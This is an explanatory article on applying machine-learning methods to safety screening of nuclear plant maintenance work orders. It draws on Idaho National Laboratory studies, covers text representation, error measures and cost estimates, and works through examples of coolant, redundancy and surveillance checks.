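# Machine learning for screening nuclear maintenance work orders: what can be automated and what engineers must decide

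## Work orders, safety screening and text classifiers

A work order authorises and describes one maintenance job on nuclear power plant equipment, such as replacing a seal or overhauling a pump. Staff at a single reactor unit complete several thousand a year, many of them while the reactor is running. "Safety screening" here means checking, before a job is scheduled, whether it could disturb the water that cools the reactor, take a backup pump out of service, shut the reactor down or delay a required test. Staff do this by reading a few lines of free text and looking things up in lists, drawings and procedures. Researchers have tried to automate parts of this work with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them.

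Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024) mapped the whole process step by step for Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*. The steps, staff roles and frequencies below come from their paper, though individual plants differ.

### From a dripping valve to a finished job

Suppose a technician sees water dripping from a valve on a charging pump. In a pressurised water reactor, charging pumps feed water into the reactor coolant system, the loop that carries heat away from the core. The technician checks whether anyone has reported the drip and, if nobody has, writes a condition report, a staff member's written account of a problem at the plant.

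The next step, condition-report screening, sorts the reports by importance. It is separate from safety screening, although Idaho's map uses the name "screening" only for this phase. Operations staff check whether the problem bears on the plant's licence conditions. Coordinators in maintenance, operations and engineering each verify the report and rate its significance. The performance-improvement group decides whether the problem impairs safety equipment and, if it does, labels the report a condition adverse to quality, a problem that the regulations require the plant to correct. The rare serious ones carry the label "significant". About five people then meet for half an hour to review the day's roughly 25 reports. By Idaho's estimates, 45% of reports lead to a work request, and maintenance staff turn 18% into work orders.

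Once our valve has a work order, safety screening begins, in a phase labelled "scoping" on the Idaho map. A maintenance employee who also holds a senior reactor operator's licence decides whether to merge the job with an existing one, how urgent it is, how important the equipment is, and whether the work must wait for an outage, a period when the reactor is shut down. About 45% of work orders go to an outage and 5% are merged into other work orders. The remaining half stay on the "online" schedule, and a cycle planner, who lays out the work weeks in advance, gives each a provisional week.

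The questions about plant effects then go to the departments. Operations staff answer most of them, and chemistry, security and engineering staff answer the rest. If an answer is "yes", the job often goes back to the cycle planner, who looks for another week or moves it to an outage. Engineers enter the job in the plant's risk model if it could change the risk, and the cycle planner weighs the week's work as a whole. This stage is also meant to be efficient. *EB 16-15a*, a bulletin from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, describes screening as classifying incoming work, setting priorities and finding the cheapest sound way to prepare and carry it out.

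A planner next turns the work order into a work package, with instructions, permits and parts, and people from the affected groups approve it. Schedulers match tasks to crews. About ten staff attend a two-hour certification meeting, the last chance for a department to challenge the week's schedule. On the day, the crew and operations staff decide together whether the plant is in a safe condition for the job to start. A supervisor approves the finished work. Slides by Idaho National Laboratory (2024) list milestones from 24 weeks before the execution week to two weeks after it. If safety screening wrongly clears a job, other people still review it before work starts.

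The valve's work order began with a condition report, as do only 1,100 of the roughly 7,500 work orders per unit per year in the Idaho estimates. About 6,000 are for preventive maintenance, which a scheduling tool generates from a standard work order and a due date, and the rest belong to upgrade projects. Preventive maintenance and upgrade jobs normally skip condition-report screening, so staff first consider how the work could affect the plant during scoping.

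### The records behind the checks

The work order names the equipment by its unique tag. The tag links to the equipment's entry in the master equipment list, the plant's equipment database, which includes labels such as system and safety class. If the labels are complete, many checks start with a lookup there.

The technical specifications are the part of the operating licence that lists the equipment that must work and how long it may be out of service. They also require many of the plant's surveillances, which are periodic tests or inspections that show equipment still works. A surveillance database holds the due dates. System drawings show how components connect, and so where the plant has redundancy, meaning two or more components or trains that can each perform the same safety function. (A train is a set of components that does one job together, such as a pump with its valves and power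 supply.) Operating procedures describe how to line up and run the equipment. Staff consult them to judge whether a job could cause a plant transient, which is an unplanned change in plant conditions such as a reactor trip or a sudden power change.

Two further sources provide information beyond the single job. Operating experience is the record of past events at this and other plants, kept so that others can learn from them. A probabilistic risk assessment is a model that estimates the likelihood of core damage when a given set of equipment is out of service.

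Some of these are much easier for software to use than others. A program can query an equipment list because it is a table. A drawing or a 60-page procedure must first go through a tool that extracts its meaning, and the Idaho team had not demonstrated such a tool for drawings.

### Turning a work order into numbers

A program cannot compare or classify a work order such as "Repack leaking valve on charging pump 1B" (an invented example) until the words have been converted into numbers.

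The Idaho team first cleaned up the text. They spelled out abbreviations ("Bkr" became "breaker"), removed employees' names, reduced words to their base forms ("leaking" became "leak") and joined fixed phrases such as "charging pump" into single terms.

The older way to get numbers is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Each term gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the document and falls with the number of documents that contain it. A common version is:

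weight = occurrences in this document × log(total documents ÷ documents containing the term)

Suppose a plant has 10,000 past work orders and the weights use base-10 logarithms. "On" occurs in all of them, so its weight is log(1) = 0. "Valve" occurs in 1,000 and has a weight of 1, "repack" occurs in 100 and has a weight of 2, and "charging pump" occurs in only 10 and has a weight of 3. The work order becomes a vector, a long row of numbers with one position for every term in the plant's vocabulary and zeros nearly everywhere.

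However, TF-IDF matches terms by their spelling. Another planner might write "Renew gland seal, make-up isolation B" for much the same job, and the two texts would share no terms.

Embeddings deal with this. An embedding is a much shorter vector, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, that a neural network produces after training on large amounts of text. Training places words and passages that occur in similar contexts close together, so "repack" and "renew gland seal" can end up near each other. The drawback is that engineers can't interpret the individual numbers, whereas with TF-IDF they can see that "charging pump" drove the result.

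Programs usually compare two texts by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 100% for vectors pointing the same way and around zero for unrelated texts. Al Rashdan and colleagues tried this on three condition reports: an invented one about a steam leak and a boric acid spill, a real one about dried boric acid, and a real one about failed ceiling lights. TF-IDF scored the two boric acid reports at 7.9% and the invented report against the lights report at 1.8%. Embeddings from MiniLM, a small language model, gave 29.0% and −3.2%, and those from the larger Falcon model gave 67.8% and 25.7%. Each method ranked the pairs correctly, but Falcon's score for the unrelated pair is close to MiniLM's score for the related one, so a cut-off tuned for one model can't be carried over to another. Three reports are too few to show how often the method works.

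### Four ways to answer a screening question

Suppose the question is whether the valve job affects equipment that the technical specifications govern.

A classifier trained on past decisions needs old work orders that staff have already answered yes or no. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the text's vector by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the old answers as closely as possible. If operators usually said yes to jobs on charging pumps, that term gets a large positive weight. The plant then chooses a threshold and flags every job that scores above it. The classifier runs quickly and needs little computing power, but it reproduces patterns in the old answers, including mistakes, and has little basis for scoring a job with no precedent. According to the Idaho map, plants may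 not have recorded the answers for this particular check at all.

A program can screen a work order without any training by looking up the equipment's tag in the master equipment list and reading off the label. Anyone can trace the result. The lookup fails if the tag is wrong, if nobody filled in the label, or if the work order names one item but the job affects the equipment next to it. Because the label describes only the equipment, the lookup also gives the same answer for painting a pump as for dismantling it.

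Similarity search uses the vectors directly to find the past work orders or condition reports closest to the new one. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) gives "Did this condition occur before?" as a typical question for it. The engineer can then read the precedents and what staff decided at the time. Since preventive maintenance repeats the same jobs on a fixed cycle, good precedents should be plentiful. Copying the old decision automatically is risky, however. A job on pump 1B may have been harmless last year but unacceptable this week because pump 1A is out of service, even if the two work orders match word for word.

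A language model reading a procedure comes closest to what the operator does. Usually a program first splits the documents into passages, finds those most similar to the work order, and gives them to the model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model returns an answer with an explanation. This method needs no past labels and can handle new wording. It can also go wrong in more ways, because the search may miss the relevant passage, and the model may misread it or make something up. The Idaho team asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, whether a tripped breaker came under an industry reporting guideline and told it to make no assumptions. The model still invented a meaning for the abbreviation URI, which stands for "Unreliability Index" in that guideline.

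That example is dated. Another model in the study, Mistral-7B, could process only about two pages at a time, too little for the longer procedures. Current models do not have this problem. Idaho's later paper, *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (2025), was more encouraging. An expert reviewed a language model's output on five tasks and concluded that it could produce the technical information needed for applications to raise a reactor's power "in certain instances". None of those tasks was a work-order check, but the 2024 verdict that this method was unready for use is still weak evidence about today's models.

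### Recall, precision and F1

Whatever the method, a plant needs to know how often it is wrong and in which direction. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 work orders, and engineers later establish that 40 of them really had the safety effect in question. (That rate is realistic. For several of the checks the Idaho estimates imply a "yes" for 2 to 10% of the jobs examined.)

| | Tool flags it | Tool clears it | Total |
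|---|---|---|---|
| Job has a safety effect | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Job has no safety effect | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the tool flags, which here is 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are true cases, which is 30 of 60, or 50%. The ten jobs in the top row that the tool clears are missed cases, or false negatives.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless when true cases are rare. It is 96% here, but a tool that cleared every work order would also score 96%, with a recall of zero.

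F1 combines recall and precision in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 60% in the example. Its formula can also be written as 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + missed cases), which shows that it counts missed cases and false alarms equally. This is a weakness in safety screening, where a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, while a missed case may let work go ahead that should have waited. A plant would normally set a high recall target first and then consider how many false alarms its staff can handle. It can't aim for recall alone, because a tool that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, with a precision of 4% in this example.

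### What the Idaho study counted

The cost estimates in the Idaho study don't use any of these measures. The team broke work management into 131 steps, each a decision phrased as a question or an action phrased as a command. Industry experts said how many minutes staff spend on each step and how often it occurs, and the consultancy ScottMadden helped validate the times. The team then assigned one or more "AI functions" to each step it thought software could take over. Of these functions, classification, comparison and review (a model reading a document) matter most for safety screening. The team based the assignments on its own experience and acknowledges in the report that they are somewhat subjective.

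Operations staff check half of all work orders against the technical specifications. Each check takes an average of 6 minutes, which works out to 3 minutes per work order overall. For 7,500 work orders a year and a staff cost of $200 an hour, the check costs $75,000 per unit per year. The study counts all of that as a possible saving.

The same method, applied to about 6,000 condition reports, 7,500 work orders and 10,000 work packages per unit per year, gives these totals:

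| Phase | Steps | Current cost per unit per year | Estimated saving | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition-report screening | 29 | $1.53M | $0.88M | 57.6% |
| Scoping, including safety screening | 34 | $2.50M | $2.13M | 85.2% |
| Planning | 24 | $7.79M | $7.72M | 99.1% |
| Scheduling | 16 | $1.96M | $1.32M | 67.2% |
| Execution | 24 | $4.45M | $1.78M | 40.1% |
| Post-execution | 4 | $0.16M | $0.14M | 84.4% |

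The headline figure is $14.5 million per unit per year, although the savings in the table add up to slightly less, about $13.97 million.

These are upper limits. Under an assumption named "Maximum Automation Credit", the study counts a step as fully automated even if the tool would only help a person do it, except that tools that suggest text while someone types get half credit. For example, the study notes that "human review is still needed" to decide whether an issue repeats earlier work, but counts 100% of the cost of that step as saved. It does the same for deciding whether a job belongs to an existing project. The estimate also covers only staff time, with nothing deducted for software, computing power or the labour of joining up databases.

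The study also leaves out rare and exceptional scenarios. That simplification is sensible for a cost estimate, since they add little to the average, but it removes much of what safety checks are meant to catch. Outage work, also excluded, is a substantial part of the job. *Optimizing nuclear plant outages* (Mandelli, St. Germain and colleagues, 2025) describes tens of thousands of activities within three or four weeks.

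According to the study, the technical specifications check takes trivial effort for most work orders and around an hour for about one in ten. Those hard cases account for the whole average of 6 minutes per work order (one-tenth of 60 minutes). On these figures, a tool that handles only the easy nine-tenths would save almost no time. Software would save substantial time only if it also replaced the hour of research on the hard cases, where a plant would be most reluctant to use it. Several other scoping checks have the same pattern.

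Later Idaho publications describe obstacles to achieving these savings. In a December 2024 talk, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) presented the potential savings alongside several open problems: categories with too few examples, categories whose meaning shifts over time or between utilities, answers that change with the wording of the prompt, and missing context. In *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants*, Al Rashdan, Tylecote and colleagues (2024) drew on discussions with one large North American utility and found older computer systems that do not exchange data well, which makes end-to-end automation hard. They concluded that some of the research may be ahead of what utilities can put into practice. The evidence comes from only one utility, but poor data exchange is a basic problem for safety screening, where answering a single question may require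 the work order, the equipment list and the week's schedule together.

The safety checks account for little of the potential saving. The largest saving in scoping, around $400,000, comes from splitting work orders into separate activities such as putting up scaffolding. The checks for effects on reactor coolant, lost redundancy, plant transients and delayed surveillances together cost about $186,000 a year, a little over 1% of the headline saving. A plant that automated everything else and left those four checks to its operators would lose almost none of the saving, so a tool for them is justified only if it catches more problems than people do.

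## Checking a work order for effects on reactor coolant

A pressurised water reactor keeps its coolant at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that the water stays liquid at around 300 °C. If the pressure falls too far, the water starts to boil, and if the water level falls too far, the fuel can lose its cooling. The level depends on the balance between the charging pumps, which add water, and the letdown line, which removes it. A job that disturbs either flow can change the level.

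Operations staff check whether each online work order, "possibly in conjunction with other scheduled work", could have an unacceptable effect on values such as coolant level and pressure. In the process mapped by Al Rashdan and colleagues, an operator compares the equipment on the order with a list of reactor coolant equipment and its associated systems. The operator also searches operating experience from other plants for signs that similar work could affect the coolant.

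At 7,500 work orders per unit per year, this comes to about 3,750 checks. Nine in ten take trivial effort, and the other 375 take around 30 minutes of research each. About 2% of all work orders, or 150 a year, get a "yes". Even if all 150 are among the 375 researched orders, the other 225 are acceptable. Operators therefore spend most of their research time confirming that suspicious-looking jobs are harmless. If a tool only detected a connection with the coolant system, operators would still have to research the same orders.

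### Words, lists and documents

Al Rashdan and colleagues propose three ways to automate the check. Word matching searches the work order for coolant-related terms. List comparison checks whether the equipment is on the coolant equipment list. In document review, a language model compares the work order with operating procedures and operating experience. They propose a classifier trained on past decisions for the technical specifications check, but not for this one.

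For example, an invented work order reads "Repack leaking valve on charging pump 1B", and the valve's tag is CH-214B. Word matching flags the order because "charging pump" is a coolant term, and list comparison flags it because CH-214B is on the list. Both methods would also flag an order to paint the valve, so the operator still doesn't know whether the work would affect reactor coolant.

In document review, the program could also retrieve the charging pump procedure and any similar past events. The model might then output the conclusion that the crew must isolate pump 1B, but that the coolant level will hold as long as pump 1A is running.

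Of the three methods, only document review covers operating experience. None of them takes the work schedule as an input, although the question includes other scheduled work.

Small changes to the example are enough to defeat each method:

| Invented case | Word matching | List comparison | Document review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve job with the correct tag | Flags it | Flags it | Clears it if pump 1A is running |
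| Valve job with the tag of a fire-water valve | Flags it | Wrongly clears it | Depends on whether the search uses the text or the tag |
| Filter change on an instrument air dryer | Wrongly clears it | Wrongly clears it | Flags it only if the search finds the right procedure |
| Letdown repair and charging test on the same day | Flags each job but not the combination | Flags each job but not the combination | May clear both |

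A program can catch some wrong equipment tags by comparing the work order's text with the description stored under the tag. If one mentions a charging pump and the other a fire-water header, a person should check the order. Correcting tags automatically is riskier. Spelling tools often pick the known term with the smallest Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. That works for correcting "pmp" to "pump", but CH-214A and CH-214B are one change apart and could be valves on different pumps. If the tag is missing, the program should return "unknown", not "no", for whether the work affects reactor coolant.

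Work on a support system can affect reactor coolant even if the system is not on the plant's list of equipment to flag. Instrument air, for example, is the compressed air that moves many of a plant's valves. At many pressurised water reactors, the letdown valves close if they lose it. If a faulty filter change on the air dryer interrupts the supply, water stops leaving the coolant system while the charging pumps keep adding more. A work order that reads "Replace filter element, air dryer 2" gives no sign of this risk. A plant could add the dryer to the list, but the same reasoning applies to power supplies, cooling water and control cabinets, and a list with all of them would flag a large share of the plant's work.

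Two jobs that are each acceptable alone can together change the amount of coolant in the system. For example, the normal letdown line might remove 75 gallons a minute and a smaller backup line 20. While a crew repairs a valve on the normal line, operators use the backup and cut the inflow to 20 to match. If another crew then starts a pump test that raises the inflow to 60, the system gains 40 gallons every minute. A model that reads one order at a time could correctly clear each job and still miss this combined effect.

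### How well word matching and document review have worked

The closest published test of word matching used operator logs. Al Rashdan and colleagues gave a topic-modelling tool, CorEx, one seed word for each kind of event, such as "shutdown". CorEx finds other words that tend to occur with the seed and scores each text accordingly. On 100 log entries labelled by an expert, its F1 score was 81.4% for shutdowns, 76.6% for startups and 68.5% for failures. Single seed words worked better than a more complex list, so adding words may not improve the method's accuracy.

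These scores look better than they are, because the baseline was 66.6%, which a tool can get by flagging every entry when half are true cases. Only about 4% of the orders that go through the coolant check get a "yes". Suppose a tool has 80% recall and 72% precision on an even mix, for an F1 of 76%. It wrongly flags about 31% of the harmless entries. At the same rates, a year of coolant checks would produce 120 correct flags, 30 missed cases and about 1,100 false alarms.

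For document review, the team gave the same logs to Phi-3, the small Microsoft model, and asked whether each entry described an equipment failure. With an expert's prompt alone, F1 was 76.3%. Adding the industry guideline's definitions of component boundaries gave 74.8%, adding its definitions of failure gave 75.6%, and adding both gave 75.7%. With only 100 entries, differences this small mean little, but the reference material clearly didn't help. That is discouraging for the coolant check, because component boundaries are the sort of thing it depends on. (A solenoid valve's boundary, for example, includes its supply breaker and control circuit.)

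A current model would probably do much better than Phi-3, but a plant would still need to test it on coolant questions. The later Idaho work has addressed other tasks. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) focus on capturing regulatory knowledge and drafting licence amendment requests. Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear also deal with licensing documents in *From Data to Evidence*. They worry that language models may produce text that the applicant's own documents don't support, so they propose a design that treats the retrieved evidence, not the model, as the authority. The same rule would suit a coolant check, with the order going to an operator if the tool can't show the passage behind its "no".

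### Searching operating experience

Similarity methods should help most in the search for precedents, since a past event may reveal a connection that nobody thought to put on a list. The published evidence is thin. In the Idaho demonstration with three condition reports, every method rated the two boric acid reports as the most similar pair, but with only three pairs, a random ranking would do that one time in three. The third report was also easy to tell apart from the others because it was about ceiling lights. A useful test would compare two jobs on the same pump, one that affects the coolant and one that doesn't. The invented boric acid report is also not very realistic, because it places the spill near a reactor core isolation cooling system. These systems belong to boiling water reactors, which don't normally have boric acid in their coolant.

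Text length is another problem, because the program has to match a terse work order with event reports that can run to several pages. Al Rashdan and colleagues consider similarity analysis ready for short texts but not yet demonstrated for large documents. *Technical Language Processing of Nuclear Power Plants Equipment Reliability Data* (Wang, Mandelli and Cogliati, 2024) reports that sentences in plant maintenance records are typically 6 to 10 words long and often ungrammatical.

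They built a similarity measure of their own. It starts from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words in a tree of categories, and scores two words as:

similarity = e^(−0.2 × l) × tanh(0.45 × d)

Here l is the number of steps between the words in the tree and d is the depth of the nearest category they share. Two words that are two steps apart score 0.66 if their shared category is five levels down, but 0.28 if it is one level down, where categories are very broad. WordNet keeps nouns and verbs in separate trees, so "calibration" and "calibrate" score 0.091. Adding embeddings raises their score to 0.715. The tool then combines the word scores with a measure of word order to compare whole sentences.

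Wang and colleagues tried it on a job much like our example. To estimate how long the job takes, they searched the records of five outages at a US plant for "valve re-packing" and kept the activities that scored above a threshold, typically set between 0.7 and 0.9. The paper doesn't count wrong or missed matches. A few bad matches matter little for an average duration, but a safety search may depend on finding a single relevant event. An empty result can mean either that there is no precedent or that the search missed it, so a plant shouldn't treat it as grounds for clearing the job.

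More recent work combines a lightweight filter with a language model. *A knowledge-informed large language model framework* (2025) covers shutdown initiating events, which could start an accident while the reactor is shut down. Prescreening excluded more than 97% of the irrelevant events, and the language model then classified the relevant ones with an average accuracy of 95.1%. This is much stronger evidence that software can sort operating experience into known categories, but deciding whether an old event is relevant to a particular upcoming job is harder.

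### Following effects through a model of the plant

An operator who knows the plant can see why the air dryer matters. Mandelli and Wang (2022) try to give software some of that knowledge in *A Model-Based Approach to Extract Health Information from Textual Data*. They diagram each piece of equipment, showing its parts and the functions those parts support, and convert the diagram into a graph that a program can search.

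One example is the sentence "Oil puddle was found in proximity of CCW Pump 1B." (CCW stands for component cooling water.) The program works out the grammar, finds the pump's tag and opens the diagram for that pump. It matches "oil" to the lubricating oil in the diagram and, because the verb is "found", records the oil as anomalous. It then follows the links from the oil to the motor, then to the pump, and finally to the pump's function of moving water. In this way it identifies a possible loss of flow from a report that mentions only oil.

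This is a form of technical language processing, which adapts language software to the vocabulary and clipped style of technical records. Wang and colleagues supply many of the necessary tools: a dictionary of abbreviations, a library of about 5,000 nuclear terms, and rules for recognising statements about the condition of equipment and about causes. They chose rules over language models partly because their specialised field had little training data, and partly to avoid sending plant data to outside servers.

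The Idaho researchers developed the method to diagnose problems that have already occurred. For screening, a program would start from the equipment in the work order and follow the links forward. For the air dryer, the path would run through the air supply, the letdown valve and the letdown flow to the coolant level. The program would flag the order because of this path, even though the text never mentions coolant. If it started from all the week's jobs at once, it could also show that the letdown repair and the charging test both lead to the coolant level.

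A path in the graph shows only that an effect is possible. Mandelli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Approaches to Generate Knowledge from Data in a Plant Reliability Context*, stress that two events with a direct link in the model may still be independent, so they also test whether the events are related in time, for instance whether a sensor reading changed after a reported fault. Screening can't use that test because the work hasn't happened yet. It can't rule out paths this way, and there will be many of them in a plant where most equipment depends on the same air, power and cooling water. The graph also doesn't show how large an effect would be. Someone has to add flow rates and limits, or simulate the job, to tell a harmless dip in level from an unacceptable one.

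Tests so far have been modest. Wang and colleagues ran their tool on a paragraph of typical report sentences about a pump. It found most of the equipment and its condition, and they counted two errors. In one, it gave the pump's condition as "test" because it had missed the word "failed". It also filed a faulty pressure gauge under the pump, which they don't count as an error, and missed a rattling safety cage because "safety cage" wasn't among the terms it recognised. The software therefore has the same weakness as the coolant equipment list, since it can't follow an effect to or from something that nobody has entered.

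The largest trial used real records from Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility that worked with the researchers. *Automated Knowledge Extraction from Plant Records to Support Predictive Maintenance* (Mandelli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers one plant's circulating water system, which carries waste heat from the turbine side to a lake or river. The researchers modelled the system from its design documents and linked the model to work orders, condition reports, shift logs and sensor data from 2012 to 2022. Plant staff checked the assumptions and early results, but the main report gives no error rates. The circulating water system has no direct safety function and only a remote link to the reactor coolant. Most of the work in the coolant check is capturing the dependencies between systems. The researchers say that once someone has done this, graphs of support systems, such as the 4,160-volt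 power supply, can be merged into the model.

Language models may reduce that labour. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) presents a chain of language-model calls that turns a written system description into a graph of goals, functions, components and the conditions for success. The test case was a simplified auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies emergency cooling water to the steam generators. A real plant has many more components, and if the model leaves out one dependency, the program may clear a job that it should have flagged, so engineers would need to check the graph's links. In *Plant Memory* (2026), which covers maintenance records in SAP software, people likewise decide what counts as true, and users can trace an answer to specific work orders and see whether someone has verified the information.

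### Reactivity and containment

Two neighbouring checks follow the same pattern. One asks whether the work could affect reactivity, which describes whether the chain reaction tends to speed up or slow down. The other asks whether it could affect the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, or the plant's ability to remove heat. The figures come from Al Rashdan and colleagues, with costs at the $200 an hour used earlier:

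| Check | What software compares the order with | Time for a hard case | Share of all orders with a "yes" | Staff cost per unit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor coolant | Coolant equipment list | 30 minutes | 2% | $37,500 |
| Reactivity | Reactivity labels in the master equipment list | 60 minutes | 2% | $75,000 |
| Containment and heat removal | Containment and heat removal labels in the master equipment list | 60 minutes | 1% | $75,000 |

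About one order in ten is a hard case in both checks, and the proposed automation again consists of word matching, list comparison and document review, with system drawings added to the documents. For reactivity, the map explicitly relies on operators' own experience to identify equipment with an indirect effect. The containment check's word list includes coolant terms, so the charging valve order could trigger both that check and the coolant check. Unless the software merges the two flags, an operator will have to clear the same job twice.

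## Checking for lost redundancy and missed surveillance tests

Nuclear plants routinely take train A of a safety system out of service for a few days and rely on train B. The danger is that a second job will disable part of train B during those days. Whoever wrote the second work order may not have known about the first.

Three steps in the process mapped by Al Rashdan and colleagues deal with this. Operations staff carry out all of them for each online work order, and about one order in ten is a hard case:

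| Check | What operators compare the order with | Time for a hard case | Share of all orders with a "yes" | Staff cost per unit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | System drawings and the work schedule | 20 minutes | 5% | $25,000 |
| Surveillance schedule | Surveillance database | 60 minutes | 5% | $75,000 |
| Technical specifications | Technical specifications | 60 minutes | 5% | $75,000 |

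Each check produces about 375 "yes" answers a year, or seven a week. This is more than twice the rate for reactor coolant. When the answer on the technical specifications is "yes", risk staff analyse the job.

To automate the redundancy check, Al Rashdan and colleagues propose comparing the equipment with redundancy labels in the master equipment list and extracting connections from system drawings. They list the work schedule as an input, but neither function uses it. The tool would therefore identify whether the equipment has a counterpart, which most safety equipment does, and an operator would still have to check whether the counterpart is available that week. Their surveillance proposal is better suited to its task because it compares the work order with the equipment and planned times in the surveillance database. They consider this kind of comparison ready for use.

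A classifier that uses only the work order's text can't do either check, because the same order may be acceptable one week and not the next. Operators find a redundancy problem in about one in ten of the orders they check. If these problems depended entirely on the week, the most accurate text-only classifier would predict "no problem" for every order and miss every problem.

### One pump out of service and three small jobs

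Suppose a crew takes charging pump 1A out of service from 06:00 on Monday to 18:00 on Wednesday to replace a seal. Pump 1B must stay available. The schedule for Tuesday includes three other jobs, all invented:

| Work order | Where the conflict shows up |
|---|---|
| Repack leaking valve on charging pump 1B | Equipment list: the valve belongs to the charging system, train B |
| Clean and inspect breaker, panel 7, cubicle 4 | Electrical drawing: the breaker feeds pump 1B's lubricating oil pump |
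| Replace fan belt, room cooler 12 | Ventilation drawing: the cooler serves pump 1B's room. An engineer must judge whether the pump can run without it |

A database query catches the valve job. It looks for two jobs on the same system but different trains whose times overlap:

start of job 1 < end of job 2, and start of job 2 < end of job 1

If the valve job runs from 08:00 to 14:00 on Tuesday, both conditions hold and the program flags the pair. With 3,750 online orders a year, an average week has about 72 jobs, which form about 2,600 possible pairs. A computer can check every pair in a moment, and again whenever the schedule changes.

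The times must cover the whole period when the equipment is unavailable, not just the crew's working hours. Operators may isolate a pump hours before the crew arrives, and the pump isn't available again until it passes any required test. The query must also include the current equipment status, because a pump that broke last night may not be on the schedule yet.

The same query misses the breaker because the equipment list assigns it to the electrical distribution system, not the charging system. The breaker's connection to pump 1B appears on a one-line diagram, a simplified drawing of the plant's power supplies. The program can follow the connection without reading the drawing if the equipment list has a field for each component's power source and somebody has filled it in.

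The room cooler is even harder to assess, because a drawing can show that it serves pump 1B's room but not how hot the room would get without it. An engineer might know that the pump can run for eight hours with the door open, or that the cooler is unnecessary in January. The job may then be acceptable with a portable fan and a time limit. If the tool treats the cooler as essential, it will produce false alarms, but if it ignores the cooler, it may miss that the job disables the only available pump.

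The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990) describes a similar event at the Palisades plant in Michigan. During a refuelling outage, staff deliberately interrupted the plant's power from the grid. This stopped the only available service water pump, which supplied cooling water to the only available diesel generator. The diesel overheated, operators stopped it, and the plant lost all AC power. The reactor was empty, but the pool that held its fuel lost cooling. Checking only the diesel and its own parts wouldn't have revealed the problem.

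### Time limits and test dates

A label in the equipment list can show that the technical specifications govern pump 1A, but not how long the pump may be out of service or how that limit changes when other equipment is unavailable. Suppose the limit is 72 hours and the seal job takes 60. If the breaker job disables pump 1B while pump 1A is out, the 72-hour limit no longer applies, and US technical specifications often require operators to start preparing for a shutdown within an hour.

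Some of the rules explicitly link the trains. When a diesel generator on one train is out of service and equipment on the other train then fails, standard US technical specifications require operators to treat the failed equipment's counterpart as inoperable within a few hours if it relies on that diesel. A program can apply this rule if it has data on how the equipment is connected and the current status of both trains. A language model could help write such rules from the licence text, and an engineer could check them once. That is safer than having a model interpret the licence for each of 3,750 orders a year.

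The surveillance check is also a comparison of dates. US technical specifications usually allow a plant to exceed a test interval by up to 25%, so a test with a 31-day interval must take place within 38.75 days of the previous one. If the crew last tested pump 1B on 1 May, the next test is due on 1 June and must take place by 8 June. A job that takes the pump out of service from 3 to 10 June is therefore acceptable only if the crew tests the pump first.

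However, the test interval can change. Operators at the Vogtle plant in Georgia normally tested each emergency diesel generator monthly. Tests became weekly after two failures in the last 20 starts or five in the last 100, according to the NRC's *Diesel Generator Failure Review and Analysis*. After one diesel failed twice in March 1990, the plant's owner planned weekly tests, according to Georgia Power's draft event report, *Loss of Offsite Power Leads to Site Area Emergency* (1990). A program still using the monthly interval would have scheduled only about one in four of those weekly tests.

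A job can also delay a test without involving the equipment being tested. If the only suitable flow gauge is in the workshop for calibration, the crew can't measure pump 1B's flow. The surveillance database may list the pump but not the gauge, so the proposed comparison would not flag the calibration job. The test procedure should list the gauge, so a language model could extract the equipment each test needs, and staff could check the list and add it to the database.

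Some jobs require a new test afterward. Vogtle staff had tested diesel 1A at the start of the 1990 outage, but they repeated some of the tests after taking the engine apart and reassembling it. According to the NRC, engineers believed they had to show again that it worked properly. Checking the dates of the earlier tests would not have revealed this need. A model that reads the job description could suggest a retest when the job is to dismantle the engine, but not when it is to wipe it down.

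### When an exact lookup is better

A learned model adds nothing useful to most of these comparisons, because a program can compare tags, train letters and dates exactly. It may even obscure the difference between trains, since embeddings usually place "charging pump 1A" and "charging pump 1B" close together. That helps in finding similar repairs, but a redundancy check depends on the letter that distinguishes the two pumps.

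The classifier that Al Rashdan and colleagues propose for the technical specifications check might pick up patterns that the equipment labels don't capture, such as types of work that operators usually consider harmless. But it would keep repeating old decisions after a licence amendment made them wrong. With a lookup, staff only have to correct the relevant rule or label.

A learned model is more useful before the lookup. If a planner writes "B charging pump oil cooler" and leaves out the tag, a language model can suggest the likely equipment and a person can confirm it. The model can also estimate from the description whether the crew will disable the equipment or only inspect it from outside. Once staff have approved the tag, the expected effect and the times, the program can do the rest with exact comparisons. If any of these three inputs is missing, the order should go to an operator.

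If the equipment list has a wrong train letter, the check gives a wrong answer every time without flagging any uncertainty. Plants can find some of these errors by comparing the list with the drawings, but this requires software that can read drawings.

### Turning drawings into a graph

Al Rashdan and colleagues did not demonstrate AI analysis of figures or tables, although the redundancy check relies on drawings and much of the information in the technical specifications is in tables. Other researchers have made progress with piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show a system's pumps, valves, instruments and pipes. They aim to turn these diagrams into searchable graphs in which each component is a node and each pipe or signal line is an edge.

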